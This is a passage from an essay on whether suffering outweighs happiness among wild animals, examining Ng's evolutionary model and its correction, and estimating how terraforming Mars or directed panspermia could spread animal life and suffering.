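### What the correction changed

The equation above was correct, but Ng used a diagram to draw a wrong conclusion from it. Groff and Ng give a counterexample in which the amount of each feeling is its cost raised to the power 3/4. This has diminishing returns, as Ng required, but at the optimum $E = n^3S$. With ten failures for each success, the successful animal's enjoyment is 1,000 times each failed animal's suffering and 100 times the suffering of all ten combined.

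With a power of 1/2 instead, total suffering equals total enjoyment for any $n$. With a power of 1/4 and ten failures per success, total suffering is about 4.6 times total enjoyment. All three curves have diminishing returns, so diminishing returns alone don't determine whether suffering exceeds enjoyment.

To find a condition that does, replace $n$ in $nS > E$ with $S'/E'$, which the first equation allows. The result is

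$$S\,S' > E\,E'$$

Each side is half the slope of a squared function. Since each failed animal's suffering takes fewer resources to produce than a successful animal's enjoyment, suffering prevails if the *square* of the cost curve also has diminishing returns. This requirement is stricter than Ng's, and Groff and Ng found no obvious biological evidence about whether real animals meet it. They concluded that evolutionary theory alone gives little reason to expect either suffering or enjoyment to prevail.

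The correction removed a proof that suffering predominates, but Groff (2019), in *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?*, stresses that it doesn't show that enjoyment predominates. He adds that many writings on wild animals cite the 1995 result, often along with other sources that rely on it, so the mistake may have influenced more people than realise it. Ng's simpler argument, that animals which die young probably have bad lives, doesn't depend on the proof. The trade-off between the number of sufferers and how much each one suffers also still holds.

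Groff and Ng also consider the case where feelings grow with the logarithm of their cost. People perceive many stimuli in roughly this way. For example, the difference between lines of 10 and 11 centimetres is about as noticeable as the difference between lines of 100 and 110. Each feeling is then $\ln(\alpha C + 1)$, where $C$ is its cost and $\alpha$ sets how much feeling a given cost produces. If $M$ is the average cost per animal, suffering prevails in species with huge broods when $\alpha M$ is well above 1, and enjoyment prevails when it is well below 1. Groff and Ng suggest that $M$ may be higher in animals with more intense experiences, which would make suffering more likely to prevail in those animals, but they aren't confident about this because $\alpha$ may be lower in larger animals.

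In this version of the model, with 300 failures for each success, as in the frog example, suffering prevails once $\alpha M$ exceeds about 1.03. Below about 0.99, the optimum is for failed animals not to suffer at all. Failed animals suffer but the survivors' enjoyment outweighs their suffering only between these two values. So for a species like this to be happy on the whole, its doomed young would almost have to feel nothing bad, and the model can't be used to determine whether that's true.

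### Whether likely suffering is mild

Some people find the trade-off reassuring about species whose members nearly all die young. They reason that if an animal can hardly avoid some kind of suffering, intense suffering would burden the animal heavily and teach it little, so natural selection should have made the suffering milder. The forum essay *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* calls this the Evening Out Argument and argues that it fails for much of what animals feel.

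The essay accepts that the argument may hold for mayflies. An adult mayfly has only a day or two to live and mate, so it would gain little from pain that made it protect an injured leg. Sea turtles are different. They may have hundreds of young, most of which die early, but a survivor can live for another 50 to 80 years and needs its limbs throughout. Every breeding turtle descends from turtles that benefited from pain for decades, so a hatchling caught by a bird probably has the same capacity for pain as the few that reach the sea and grow old.

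Ng's model doesn't capture this well, because it assumes that selection reduces the energy used in suffering by animals that fail to reproduce. A turtle about to be eaten has no further use for its energy, so using its last few calories on agony doesn't affect its chance of reproducing. Selection could still favour hatchlings that develop the nerves for pain later, since the survivors would save the energy needed to build them early. But those hatchlings would also be unable to feel pain at an age when it might help them survive.

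Hunger is another difficulty, because it drives an animal to look for food now, and an animal that got used to it would stop foraging. Selection therefore keeps hunger from fading, however common it is. The essay adds that some suffering has no function. An animal may be unable to do anything about an internal parasite, and arthritis in old age hardly affects how many young it has had. Chronic bliss is much less likely to persist, because an animal that felt wonderful whatever it did would probably neglect to eat.

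The essay claims more generally that background feelings should lean towards the negative, because a body can be in the wrong state in many ways and in the right one in few. This part is less convincing. A room can be at many wrong temperatures, but a good thermostat keeps it near the right one most of the time. How much of its life a frog spends hungry or frightened depends on how well it corrects these states, which researchers would have to learn by observing frogs.

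The essay recommends remaining uncertain or studying individual animals closely. It quotes a comment in which Groff agrees that arguments from evolutionary costs are very speculative and deserve fairly little weight. That applies equally to the versions that favour pessimism.

### The case for happier lives

In *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom* (2025), Walter Veit summarises *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, his 2023 paper with Heather Browning, as arguing that the common belief that wild animals have terrible lives lacks empirical support. He and Browning did not claim that wild lives are wonderful, and they called for much more data. Their paper therefore defends doubt more than a happy view of nature, but doubt is enough to undermine any argument that treats the misery of wild animals as established.

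Veit also argues that the capacities for pleasure and pain evolve together. A vole leaving its burrow has to weigh the danger against its need for food, and it can do this better if it feels both fear and appetite. On this view, natural selection wouldn't produce animals that could only suffer. This is a good reason to doubt that wild animals' lives are unbroken misery, but an animal that feels both could still feel nine times as much pain as pleasure. Veit says that a capacity for suffering could help animals survive and reproduce even if their lives contained more suffering than happiness.

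*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* cites Mikkelson (2018) and York (2024) as giving some support to the idea that pleasure exceeds suffering in nature, and says that Peter Godfrey-Smith (2024) makes a similar case when discussing the return of wild animals to parts of the Earth. It cites Mikkelson as suggesting that a fish's or turtle's pleasure in eating might make up for the early deaths of most of its siblings. According to the draft, York's work supports the idea only if one considers just vertebrates, most of which are fish. The draft describes all these arguments as weak.

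Suppose an adult animal has five good years, or about 1,825 good days, and 300 of its siblings die young, after they have begun to feel. The adult's happiness outweighs their suffering if about six good days can make up for the suffering in each short life. That seems quite possible if a hatchling dies in seconds. It is harder to believe if the hatchling starves over several days, and someone who gives agony special weight would probably reject it.

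### Larvae and insects

The balance of suffering and happiness depends more on how many young animals can feel when they die than on almost anything else. Tomasik cites a 2005 report by the European Food Safety Authority, which found that most fish and amphibian larvae are not well developed at hatching but develop rapidly afterwards. Octopuses and their relatives are well developed when they hatch and probably have the potential for awareness some time before. A tadpole may therefore feel nothing if it dies on its first day, but a good deal if it dies a few weeks later.

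The young of many egg-laying vertebrates can hatch early when they detect vibrations like those of a predator, which Tomasik takes as a further hint that feeling begins early. But a reflex could produce the same behaviour. Ng points out that a person's hand withdraws from a flame before the pain reaches the brain. Tomasik concludes that a "nontrivial fraction" of the young may be conscious when they die. In the table, a fraction of 1% corresponds to 30 good days, and 10% corresponds to 300.

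Ng proposed a test for sentience. He argued that consciousness uses energy, so it should survive natural selection only if it helps an animal make flexible choices. Species that respond to everything in fixed ways should therefore not be conscious. The test would be hard to apply. A goose that starts to roll an egg back to her nest will finish the movement even if someone takes the egg away. This looks automatic, but conscious beings can act this way too. Ng once found himself pushing in his car's choke just after he had seen that it was already in. Frogs are also a difficult case, since they respond to small moving objects and may starve among insects that keep still.

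Veit considers it highly probable that mammals, birds, fish, crabs and octopuses have experiences. Insects are more doubtful. Some praying mantises keep feeding or mating despite severe injuries, which could mean that they feel no pain or can suppress it. But a 2011 experiment by Melissa Bateson and colleagues, which Veit cites, found pessimistic biases in agitated honeybees, and many scientists treat similar biases in mammals as a sign of bad mood.

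Insects could easily account for most of the total welfare of wild animals. Tomasik cites an estimate of 10¹⁸ insects, whereas estimates for fish range from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. If the average insect's welfare were even a thousandth as large as the average fish's, insects would matter at least as much as fish. A housefly lays only 75 to 200 eggs, so far fewer of its offspring die for each one that survives than is the case for a bullfrog, but an adult fly also has just a few weeks to enjoy life. Tomasik accepts that an animal with a small brain may feel less intensely. Given their numbers, though, ignoring insects would require a good deal of confidence that they feel nothing.

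### Comparing pleasure with pain

Even if biologists knew exactly which animals can feel, they would still need to know where the neutral point between suffering and happiness lies. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) explains the problem using software that learns from numerical rewards. Suppose a program runs for exactly 100 steps and must choose between two plans with total rewards of −50 and −40. It picks the second. Adding 1 to the reward at every step raises the totals to +50 and +60, and the program still picks the second. Its behavior is the same, although all its rewards might have been negative before the change and positive after it.

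The same could be true of a frog. Its choices show that it prefers a full stomach to an empty one, but the empty stomach might be agonising or only slightly less pleasant. We could find out for the program by letting it end its own run, which it will do when everything ahead is negative. This test doesn't work for animals, because natural selection removes those that give up easily, however bad their lives are.

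An opposing view is that behaviour does show where zero is. If a robot still screams for help after someone has raised all its reward numbers, it is odd to say that its pain has gone. On this view, a state can be painful even if its number isn't below zero, and an animal that writhes and cries out is suffering whatever its reward numbers are. That makes severe pain easier to recognise, but it doesn't help much with milder states, because nobody can tell from watching whether a fish hanging in the current is content or feels nothing.

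The available evidence may also be skewed towards misery. Rethink Priorities quotes a 2019 review by Webb and colleagues, which found that animal welfare science has studied bad experiences much more than good ones. Early researchers wanted to prevent suffering in captive animals, so they looked for signs of it, such as pigs hurting their noses on concrete because they have nothing to root in, or hens frustrated because they can't dust-bathe. Such studies are little help in judging how a pig feels in a forest, where it can root all day but may also go hungry.

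Severe suffering is clearly very common in nature, but it is much harder to tell whether it outweighs happiness there. The answer could depend on what share of larvae can feel, how much weight one gives to a painful death, and whether insects count. For species that have thousands of young, the more natural guess seems to be that suffering outweighs happiness if more than a few per cent of the young that die can feel. Critics of spreading life would overstate their case if they presented this guess as a finding.

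### Whether evolution elsewhere would repeat the pattern

O'Brien's *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* argues that natural selection favours scarcity and antagonism, which tend to bring suffering. The argument would also apply to life on other planets. Living things multiply until something stops them, so food or space eventually runs short. Their bodies also contain nutrients, so other creatures can do well by eating them or living inside them.

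Early deaths are almost inevitable on any world where animals evolve. A lineage whose pairs each had exactly two young would shrink with every accident, so successful animals have to produce more young than they need to replace themselves. But scarcity doesn't determine how many extra young they have, since populations with small families can be as stable as those with huge ones. A world where animals had few young and cared for them would still have scarcity and predators, but far fewer animals would die young for each one that lived long.

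*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* argues more directly that natural selection favours pain itself. Pain steers animals away from injury and illness, and it seems simple enough to evolve naturally. The draft cites a 2015 study by Kubanek and colleagues for the claim that punishment guides behaviour better than reward does. Missing a reward can cause frustration, which is unpleasant, while escaping a punishment seems to bring little enjoyment. The draft therefore concludes that even an ecosystem that looks nothing like ours would probably contain comparable suffering.

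The claim about usefulness is plausible. Veit has also argued that the link between the evolution of complex animal bodies and pleasure and pain is close to necessary. But he allows that natural selection might have found another way, since most of what a brain does is unconscious, including much of its evaluation of conditions inside and outside the body. If unconscious evaluation can also guide complex choices, a planet might have active, intelligent animals that feel nothing.

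The draft's argument about punishment is weaker. If pain guides behaviour more effectively than pleasure, selection might favour its use more often, but less pain might also be enough. And if pleasure and pain evolve together, as Veit thinks, any argument that pain will appear on another planet also applies to pleasure. So the draft gives a good reason to expect suffering on any world with animals, but a much weaker reason to expect more suffering than happiness.

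Nobody can check these arguments against a second planet. Life on Earth shows that evolution can produce animals like bullfrogs and botflies, but not how often it would. Ng's list of species with large broods includes fish, frogs, lobsters, oysters and insects, whose ancestors diverged long ago, which suggests that this way of reproducing is more than a fluke. Still, these animals all inherited the same basic cell machinery and evolved on the same planet, so they are not fully independent cases.

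Microbes from Earth would carry that machinery to a new planet, so Earth is a better guide to seeded worlds than to worlds where life began separately. But nothing in a bacterium determines whether its descendants will have large broods or painful deaths. Sivula notes that even the step from microbes to complex life may be improbable. Any animals that did evolve could differ from frogs in ways nobody has imagined.

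According to the draft, there is no good reason to expect animals on a seeded planet to suffer less or more than animals on Earth. That seems right as a starting point, so the best estimate for a seeded planet is the estimate for Earth, with more uncertainty in both directions. People who are agnostic about whether suffering outweighs happiness on Earth should be at least as agnostic about the seeded planet. The added uncertainty doesn't favour either side unless one gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

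### Imported animals and animals that evolve from microbes

Terraforming is easier to predict, because the animals would belong to species that people already know. Planners might have trouble leaving out every species with large broods, since most people expect lakes to have fish and meadows to have insects. But they could estimate how many animals would die young from records of the same species on Earth.

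Planners would know less about how the animals would feel in their new home. Michael St Jules argues in *Changes in conditions are a priori bad for average animal welfare* that we should expect animals to do worse when their surroundings change. Each species has adapted to a certain range of temperatures, diseases and competitors, so a random change is more likely to harm its members than to help them. He considers whether disruption might instead benefit animals, but thinks it would do so only if the change were small. Moving a fox to Mars would be a large change. But planners wouldn't be choosing changes at random, and could make clear improvements such as leaving the fox's parasites behind.

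The first generations might also do better than their relatives on Earth, because an empty forest has plenty of food and more than two young per pair would survive. An example from Ng, which uses asexual animals to keep the sums simple, shows how suffering could still outweigh happiness. Suppose each adult has ten young, of which three survive, and that each survivor's life is worth 2 units of welfare while each early death counts for −1. The young then have a total welfare of 3 × 2 − 7 = −1, and this net suffering triples every generation along with the population. If each adult had only five young, of which two survived, the total would be 2 × 2 − 3 = +1, and net happiness would double every generation.

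A population boom among imported animals wouldn't last. Ten animals that tripled in number every generation would have about 35 billion living descendants after twenty generations, so even a planet would fill up quickly. After that, unless someone controlled births, offspring beyond an average of one per parent would die before reproducing, as in any stable population. Over millions of years the imported species would also evolve, and records from Earth would become less useful as a guide to their lives.

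Planners would have no useful records of animals that had yet to evolve from microbes. They wouldn't know how many young the animals would have, how soon the young would begin to feel, or what would kill them. They could predict with some confidence that there would be competition, disease or something like it, and many early deaths, but not whether suffering would outweigh happiness.

### Evidence that would change the estimate

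For Earth, it would probably be most useful to learn when young fish and other larvae begin to feel, and how many die each day. If nearly all of them died in the first few days and feeling began in the second week, the share that suffers might fall from 10% to 0.1%, and each adult in the frog example would have to outweigh three short lives instead of 300. If feeling began before hatching, the pessimists' case would become much stronger. Finding out when feeling begins is harder than counting deaths, which is slow but routine. Researchers could at least compare how brain structures develop with when the animals start to make flexible choices.

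Researchers would also need to learn how long different deaths last and how adults feel between emergencies. Veit describes evidence they could combine, including an animal's decisions, facial and vocal expressions, hormones and nervous system activity. They would have to look for signs of pleasure as carefully as for signs of distress, in wild fish and insects as well as in dogs. A study that found adult herring mostly content would support the optimists only if the larvae's deaths were few or mild enough.

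Ng's model would be more useful if biologists could measure how much feelings burden an animal. Groff and Ng suggest looking at the energy the brain uses or the chemicals it has to make, but the main burden might be less tangible, such as distraction at a dangerous moment. And if emotions evolved mainly to focus an animal's attention, rather than to reward success and punish failure, the model would be wrong even with perfect measurements.

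Animals on a second planet would be better evidence about suffering and happiness on other worlds than any amount of theory, if life there had begun independently. Microbes on Mars would show that life is common, but would not be evidence about suffering. Until someone finds a planet with animals, the nearest substitute is to compare animals on Earth that developed complex brains separately, such as octopuses and mammals, to see whether pain works the same way in both. Terraformers could run an easier test by keeping a few dozen frogs in an enclosed habitat for several generations, watching how they fared, and stopping the breeding if they did badly.

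## How likely it is that animals would be spread, and in what numbers

Animals could not live outdoors on Mars as it is now. The planet's average temperature is about −65°C, and its air is so thin that liquid water on the surface soon freezes or boils away. People would first have to warm Mars, spread plants across much of it, and wait for the plants to make oxygen. Recent research gives a rough timescale for each stage, and making the oxygen takes by far the longest.

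### Warming Mars

Early proposals for terraforming Mars relied on the carbon dioxide frozen at its poles and trapped in its soil. A little warming would release some of the gas, which would trap heat and release more. In 2018, the planetary scientists Bruce Jakosky and Christopher Edwards estimated that far too little was available. *The climate and potential habitability of a warm and oxygenated Mars* (Braude, Kite and colleagues, 2026) cites their estimate that the known reserves in ice and soil would give an atmosphere of only about 20 hectopascals (hPa). Surface pressure on Mars is now about 6 hPa, compared with about 1,013 hPa at sea level on Earth.

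Researchers then turned to methods that don't depend on that gas. In 2024, Ansari and colleagues proposed releasing tiny engineered particles that let most sunlight in but stop much of the planet's heat from escaping. They assumed the particles would spread through the air like natural dust. *Atmospheric dynamics of IR-active particles released from Mars' surface* (2025) models how the particles would move, since they would heat the air around them and might rise with it.

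*A research roadmap for assessing the feasibility of warming Mars* (Kite, Essunfeld and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 3 million tonnes of particles would have to be in the air at once, about a ten-thousandth of the mass of artificial greenhouse gas needed for the same warming. Kite and colleagues assume that shipping to Mars will eventually cost $2,000 a kilogram, compared with an advertised price of about $100,000 today. Even at $2,000 a kilogram, sending 3 million tonnes would cost $6 trillion. Factories on Mars would therefore probably have to make the particles from local materials, which nobody has shown to be practical.

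Warming a small area is easier. A layer of aerogel (a very light, transparent insulator) about 3 centimetres thick can warm the ground beneath it by more than 60°C. Mirrors in orbit could double the sunlight on a patch two kilometres across, although this would require about 750 square kilometres of mirror.

By two estimates, the whole of Mars could warm within decades. Stork and DeBenedictis (2025), in *An Introduction to Mars Terraforming*, suggest 30°C of warming in 30 years, enough for plants to grow outdoors in some places. DeBenedictis, Kite and colleagues (2025), in *The case for Mars terraforming research*, say more cautiously that the planet could warm well within the century. Both estimates come from people who want this research to go ahead, and Stork and DeBenedictis work at Pioneer Labs, which engineers microbes for Mars. The estimates describe what might be possible with funding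 and working factories.

Kite and colleagues also assume that someone would have to keep supplying particles or sunlight, because they don't expect Mars to eventually stay warm by itself. Mars has no ocean and little air to store heat, so its temperature adjusts to a change in the energy balance in less than a year. Life on Mars might eventually produce gases that keep the planet warm, but until then, animals there would depend on machines that people could switch off or neglect.

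Current plans are much smaller. The Italian Space Agency has a plant-growing experiment due to fly on the first SpaceX landing on Mars. Stork and DeBenedictis also list a proposed lander for 2031 that would test warming particles and try to grow organisms on Martian materials. Kite and colleagues report general agreement that the search for existing Martian life should come first. If scientists found some, people might be much less willing to add life from Earth.

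### From microbes to breathable air

The first outdoor organisms would probably be microbes in ice-covered lakes, like those in parts of Antarctica. They would need to tolerate salt, cold and perchlorates, chemicals in Martian soil that are toxic to many living things. Some microbes can cope with each of these stresses separately, and DeBenedictis and colleagues think that engineers might combine the necessary traits in one organism. Kite and colleagues think that releasing life onto open ground is at least decades away.

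What could live there next depends on the air pressure. Braude and colleagues ran the first three-dimensional climate simulations of a Mars with an oxygen-rich atmosphere and compared the results with the needs of ten species, including a cyanobacterium, a lichen, a Siberian pine, wheat and humans. At about 30 hPa, temperatures would suit lichen and moss. Forests could start to grow at about 60 hPa in the Hellas Basin, a deep crater where the air is thickest, and crops could grow at around 60 to 100 hPa. Above about 150 hPa, humans could breathe outdoors in the lowest places.

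Braude and colleagues estimate the time for the first step from the rate at which plants and microbes make oxygen. Raising the pressure from 18 to 30 hPa takes about 4.7 × 10¹⁶ kilograms of oxygen. At the start, cyanobacteria might produce up to 7 × 10¹² kilograms a year, and once lichen and plants could grow over a large area, the total might reach 10¹⁴. Dividing the mass by these rates gives

$$\frac{4.7\times10^{16}}{7\times10^{12}} \approx 7{,}000 \text{ years} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{4.7\times10^{16}}{10^{14}} \approx 500 \text{ years}$$

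If production then stayed at the higher rate, going from 30 to 60 hPa would take about 1,200 more years, and reaching 150 hPa would take another 3,500. The whole process would take roughly 5,000 to 11,000 years, which fits Stork and DeBenedictis's figure of 10,000 for a planet-wide oxygen atmosphere. These numbers are optimistic because the higher rate assumes that Martian plants are as productive as tussock grass on Earth, and the simulations leave out dust, shortages of water and nutrients, and soil chemistry.

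It may be impossible to make that much oxygen. When a plant grows, it splits water, releases the oxygen and attaches the hydrogen to carbon. If the plant rots, the reaction reverses and uses up the oxygen. So for every molecule of oxygen left in the air, one carbon atom must stay buried, and 20 hPa of carbon dioxide can yield at most 20 hPa of oxygen. To make more oxygen, microbes would have to transfer the hydrogen to something else, such as iron oxides or sulphates in the soil, so that the carbon could return to the air. Stork and DeBenedictis list a shortage of such materials as a potential "showstopper". If there aren't enough, people could bring water and gases from elsewhere at great expense, or split water with machines and find somewhere to put the hydrogen.

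Mars may also have too little nitrogen, which plants and animals need to make proteins. There is very little in the air and some in the soil, but researchers have measured the soil's nitrogen at only a couple of sites.

### When animals could arrive

Researchers who study terraforming hardly mention animals. Humans are the only animals among Braude and colleagues' ten species, and DeBenedictis and colleagues describe the last phase as having complex plants "but not necessarily animal life". Tomasik quotes a 2011 review by Martyn Fogg, which called animal life on Mars a "distant, although not impossible" prospect. In a guest post for Animal Charity Evaluators, Tomasik guessed that terraforming would take thousands to hundreds of thousands of years, if it's possible at all.

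The table combines the stages. The times in the last three rows assume the optimistic oxygen rates above and count from the point when Mars is warm and its known carbon dioxide is in the air.

| Stage | Rough time needed | Animals that might live outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Warming by 30°C | Decades, once large-scale work begins | None |
| Microbes in lakes and wet soil | Soon after warming | None |
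| Lichen and moss, at 30 hPa | 500 to 7,000 years | Perhaps some microscopic soil animals |
| First forests, at 60 hPa | 1,700 to 8,000 years | Perhaps some insects and worms |
| Air that humans can breathe in the lowest places, at 150 hPa | 5,000 to 11,000 years | Mammals, birds and fish |

The entries in the right-hand column are guesses. Some insects and worms need much less oxygen than mammals do, and settlers might want them to improve the soil or break down dead plants. If so, the first wild animals on Mars would be those whose capacity to suffer is most doubtful, and they could arrive thousands of years before any mammal.

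Animals could live indoors much sooner than outdoors. DeBenedictis and colleagues calculate that photosynthesis or water-splitting could fill a dome 100 metres tall with breathable oxygen in one or two years. Kite and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which the US National Academies ask the first human missions to study "an integrated ecosystem of plants, microbes, and animals". A settlement with domes could therefore have fish in tanks or even birds in a small wood within decades of its founding. These animals would be few and would live alongside people.

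Large numbers of wild animals on Mars are very unlikely in this century or the next few. *Mars terraforming new research observations to overhaul the red planet* quotes DeBenedictis and colleagues as saying that full terraforming "would be (at least) a multicentury project, during which Earth's politics will change". If the oxygen estimates are right, successive governments or companies would have to support the project for longer than any institution on Earth has lasted, unless much better technology shortened the work.

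### Sending microbes to other stars

Directed panspermia needs far less equipment. In describing the proposal that Soryl and Sandberg examine, Centauri Dreams notes that NASA has already launched five spacecraft that will leave the solar system. The proposed payload is a 1-kilogram container of freeze-dried bacterial spores, each in a sheath that blocks ultraviolet light and dissolves in water. The container wouldn't need electronics, because warmth from the star it approached would expand part of the mechanism and open it, scattering spores through the zone where planets might have liquid water.

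This method wastes nearly all the payload, but even a small payload holds so many cells that some could land alive. If a dried cell weighs about a trillionth of a gram, a kilogram contains some 10¹⁵ cells. Even if only one in a trillion landed alive, a thousand would survive. Centauri Dreams' *Probing the Likelihood of Panspermia* describes research suggesting that a small fraction of spores could survive both the journey and an impact at very high speed.

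A craft travelling at the speed of the Voyager probes, about 17 kilometres a second, would take around 75,000 years to reach the nearest star. Soryl and Sandberg point to *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium that can survive a radiation dose of 140,000 grays when dried and frozen. They compare this to hundreds of millions of years of background radiation on Earth, but radiation is much stronger in space. At roughly 0.2 grays a year, about the level measured on the way to Mars, the bacterium would receive that dose in 700,000 years. That is long enough to reach nearby stars even at Voyager's speed. Reaching the far side of the galaxy would require a faster craft, thicker shielding or tougher microbes.

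Gros's Genesis Project would send spacecraft carrying either gene factories, which would assemble microbes on arrival, or cryogenic pods, which would keep them frozen on the way. According to Universe Today's *Seeding the Milky Way with Life Using Genesis Missions*, the project would choose planets that could support life but probably wouldn't produce it by themselves. Centauri Dreams reports that McKay, Davies and Worden considered putting microbes into comets passing through the solar system on their way to other stars. A comet needs no propulsion and provides a good deal of shielding, but the senders can't choose where it goes.

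Soryl and Sandberg also say that genetic changes could speed up evolution on the new planet by a factor of about 1,000. On Earth, animals appeared roughly three billion years after the first microbes, so this would cut the wait to about three million years. A thousandfold speedup of the whole process is hard to believe. Engineers might make microbes mutate faster or swap genes more readily, but large animals also need plenty of oxygen, which took billions of years to build up on Earth, and faster mutation alone wouldn't supply it.

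Animals might be able to live sooner on a planet whose air already contains oxygen, because microbes wouldn't need to make it first. Gros has written about lifeless planets of this kind around red dwarfs, but Crick and Orgel expected many lifeless planets to have no free oxygen.

### What must happen before a seeded planet adds suffering

A successful launch is only the beginning. For a probe to cause suffering that would not have occurred anyway, all of the following must be true:

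1. The microbes reach the planet.
2. The planet has no life, and would not have had any later without the probe.
3. The microbes survive there and multiply.
4. Some of their descendants evolve sentience.
5. Nobody takes over the planet before that happens.
6. Nothing else wipes out the life first, such as an asteroid or a change in the star.

Suppose that each condition has a 30% chance of holding, given that the ones above it hold. The chance that they all hold is

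$$0.3^6 \approx 0.00073$$

or about 1 in 1,400. The 30% is only a placeholder, and the result is very sensitive to it. At 50% for each condition, the chance is 1 in 64, and at 10% it is one in a million.

The conditions also affect one another. If microbes can easily travel between stars and settle on new planets, then natural impacts or another civilization may already have carried life to the most suitable ones. So a planet that is still lifeless may be a bad place to live. Gros's planets would avoid this problem if he is right that they could support life even though it couldn't begin there. But as McKay, Davies and Worden recognised, the senders could hardly prove from Earth that a planet had no life.

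The biggest obstacle may be that machines from Earth would take over seeded planets for other uses before animals evolved. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so machines travelling at 1% of the speed of light could cross it in 10 million years, plus stops. If animals take billions of years to evolve, the machines could reach nearly any seeded planet first. Tomasik thinks a civilization advanced enough to spread microbes would probably also send self-replicating spacecraft. That seems too strong, since a kilogram of spores is much simpler than a machine that can copy itself, and people might send spores and then die out. But if humanity survives and expands, it would have plenty of time to overtake its own probes. If animals evolved in only three million years, they might appear before the machines arrived.

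A single probe with a 1 in 1,400 chance of producing animals would almost certainly produce none. The expected number is still large because a living planet can hold so many animals. If a planet with animals had 10¹⁵ fish, the high estimate for Earth, the expected number from one probe would be about 700 billion fish alive at any time. That is eight times the estimated number of wild mammals on Earth, and the fish populations might last for hundreds of millions of years. Whether adding these fish would be good or bad depends on how their lives would go.

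More launches make it more likely that animals will evolve somewhere. Mautner's plan to seed a few hundred solar systems would have about a 20% chance of producing animals on at least one planet, if there were 300 suitable planets and the outcomes were independent. They probably aren't independent, because they all depend on how easily sentience evolves from bacteria. If it almost never does, nearly all 300 planets will have no sentient life, and if it evolves easily, animals might appear on several.

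Accidental contamination is less likely to matter. Microbes on a lander could establish themselves elsewhere in the solar system, but no planet or moon there seems able to support complex animals without terraforming.

### How many animals there could be

Earth has about 88 billion wild mammals, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ fish and perhaps 10¹⁸ insects, and a terraformed Mars would have fewer of each. Its surface is about as large as Earth's land, but Stork and DeBenedictis expect lakes and seas to cover only 5 to 10% of it, or about 2 to 4% of the area of Earth's oceans. If fish were as dense there as in Earth's oceans, Mars would have between 200 billion and 40 trillion. The land would be short of nitrogen and cold, as the planet would average −5°C. If it supported a tenth as many animals per square kilometre as land on Earth, it would have about 10¹⁷ insects and several billion mammals.

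These numbers are enormous, but they come to a few per cent of Earth's wild fish and about a tenth of its insects. Terraforming Mars would therefore not come close to doubling the number of wild animals. People would have to terraform many planets to multiply wild animal suffering.

There may be many planets to use. A common estimate, based on data from NASA's Kepler telescope, is that our galaxy has roughly 300 million planets that might be habitable. If people made just 1% of them green, and each had a tenth as much wildlife as Earth, the total would be 300,000 times Earth's present wildlife. (Other galaxies would add more, though delay gradually puts them out of reach.)

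Built habitats could provide even more room. *A vision for anthropocentrism to supplant wild animal suffering* (kbog, 2019) argues that using a whole planet to hold "one thin biosphere" is a gigantic waste. Nearly all the rock only supplies gravity and blocks radiation. A rotating habitat can replace the gravity, and a few metres of shell can block the radiation.

Space habitats would need far less material per square metre of land than a planet contains. Mars has about 4.4 million tonnes of material for each square metre of its surface. Three metres of rock shielding weighs about 9 tonnes per square metre, so 10 tonnes is a reasonable guess for a habitat. At that figure, Ceres, the largest asteroid, could supply habitats with about 630 times Earth's land area, though it has less than a six-hundredth of the mass of Mars. Some of its material would be unsuitable, and buildings and machinery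 would add to the mass needed. But even at 60 tonnes per square metre, Ceres would provide about 100 times Earth's land area.

One can compare the ways of spreading animals by multiplying the probability of each future by the amount of wildlife in it. All the probabilities in the table below are invented, and so are most of the amounts. Amounts are given as multiples of the amount of wildlife on Earth now.

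| Future | Chance | Amount of wildlife if it happens | Expected amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| People terraform only Mars | 10% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| People seed 300 planets with microbes | 10% | 0.2 on average | 0.02 |
| People turn Ceres into habitats and leave 1% of the area wild | 1% | 6.3 | 0.06 |
| People terraform 3 million planets | 0.1% | 300,000 | 300 |

The last row makes up nearly the whole total, although it has by far the lowest chance. Even if that chance were a thousand times lower, the row would still exceed the other three combined. If habitats were built from the material of whole planets rather than one asteroid, the habitat row could be just as large. The expected number of animals is therefore a poor guide to what will probably happen. It depends almost entirely on whether a civilization that spreads across the galaxy would want wild places, and how much of its territory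 it would give them.

The table leaves out how long each kind of wildlife would last and how soon people could influence it. A probe carrying microbes could launch within decades, while terraforming millions of planets is so far off that people would probably have centuries to debate the effects on animals first. Someone who wants to affect the outcome now might therefore give panspermia more weight than its row alone would justify.

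### Machines and built habitats could leave little room for wildlife

Animals are harder to send into space than machines. They need food, air and protection from radiation, and their muscles waste away without gravity. Tomasik points out that machines need electricity, which is easier to provide than a varied diet, and that machines are easier to shield. Robots have been exploring Mars for decades, and no human has gone there yet.

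Machines may also be much better than living things at whatever a civilization settles the galaxy to do. A nerve carries signals at between 1 and 120 metres per second, while electronic signals can approach the speed of light. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor can run about two billion cycles a second. People can copy software in moments, but a child takes years to grow up. One processor cycle may not do as much as one neuron firing, and efficiency isn't the same as value. Still, these comparisons suggest that a civilization trying to get the most thinking or production out of a star's energy would build computers before it planted forests.

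In a comment on kbog's essay, Denis Drescher applies this to travel between stars. He thinks sending machines to other solar systems will probably become much easier than sending living things, and machines don't need a terraformed planet. He therefore expects terraforming to stay within our solar system, if it happens at all. That would limit it to Mars and perhaps a few other places, which would add only a fraction as much wildlife as Earth has.

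kbog expects little terraforming even here. He puts a 60% chance on people settling a readily habitable planet around another star before they broadly terraform anything in the solar system. This is a personal guess, and it may underestimate how attractive Mars is to people who can reach it in months. His argument about later periods is stronger. By the time terraforming is affordable, engineers may be able to build habitats that use the same material far better. Wild terraformed planets would then appear only in the gap between those two developments, and kbog thinks they would make up a small part of all the animal life there will ever be.

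The slow build-up of oxygen strengthens this argument. If it takes 5,000 years on Mars before deer could live outdoors, the gap must last at least that long. A civilization that can warm a planet seems unlikely to go 5,000 years without making progress in building habitats. It would probably have put domes or rotating cities everywhere people wanted to live long before the air was breathable.

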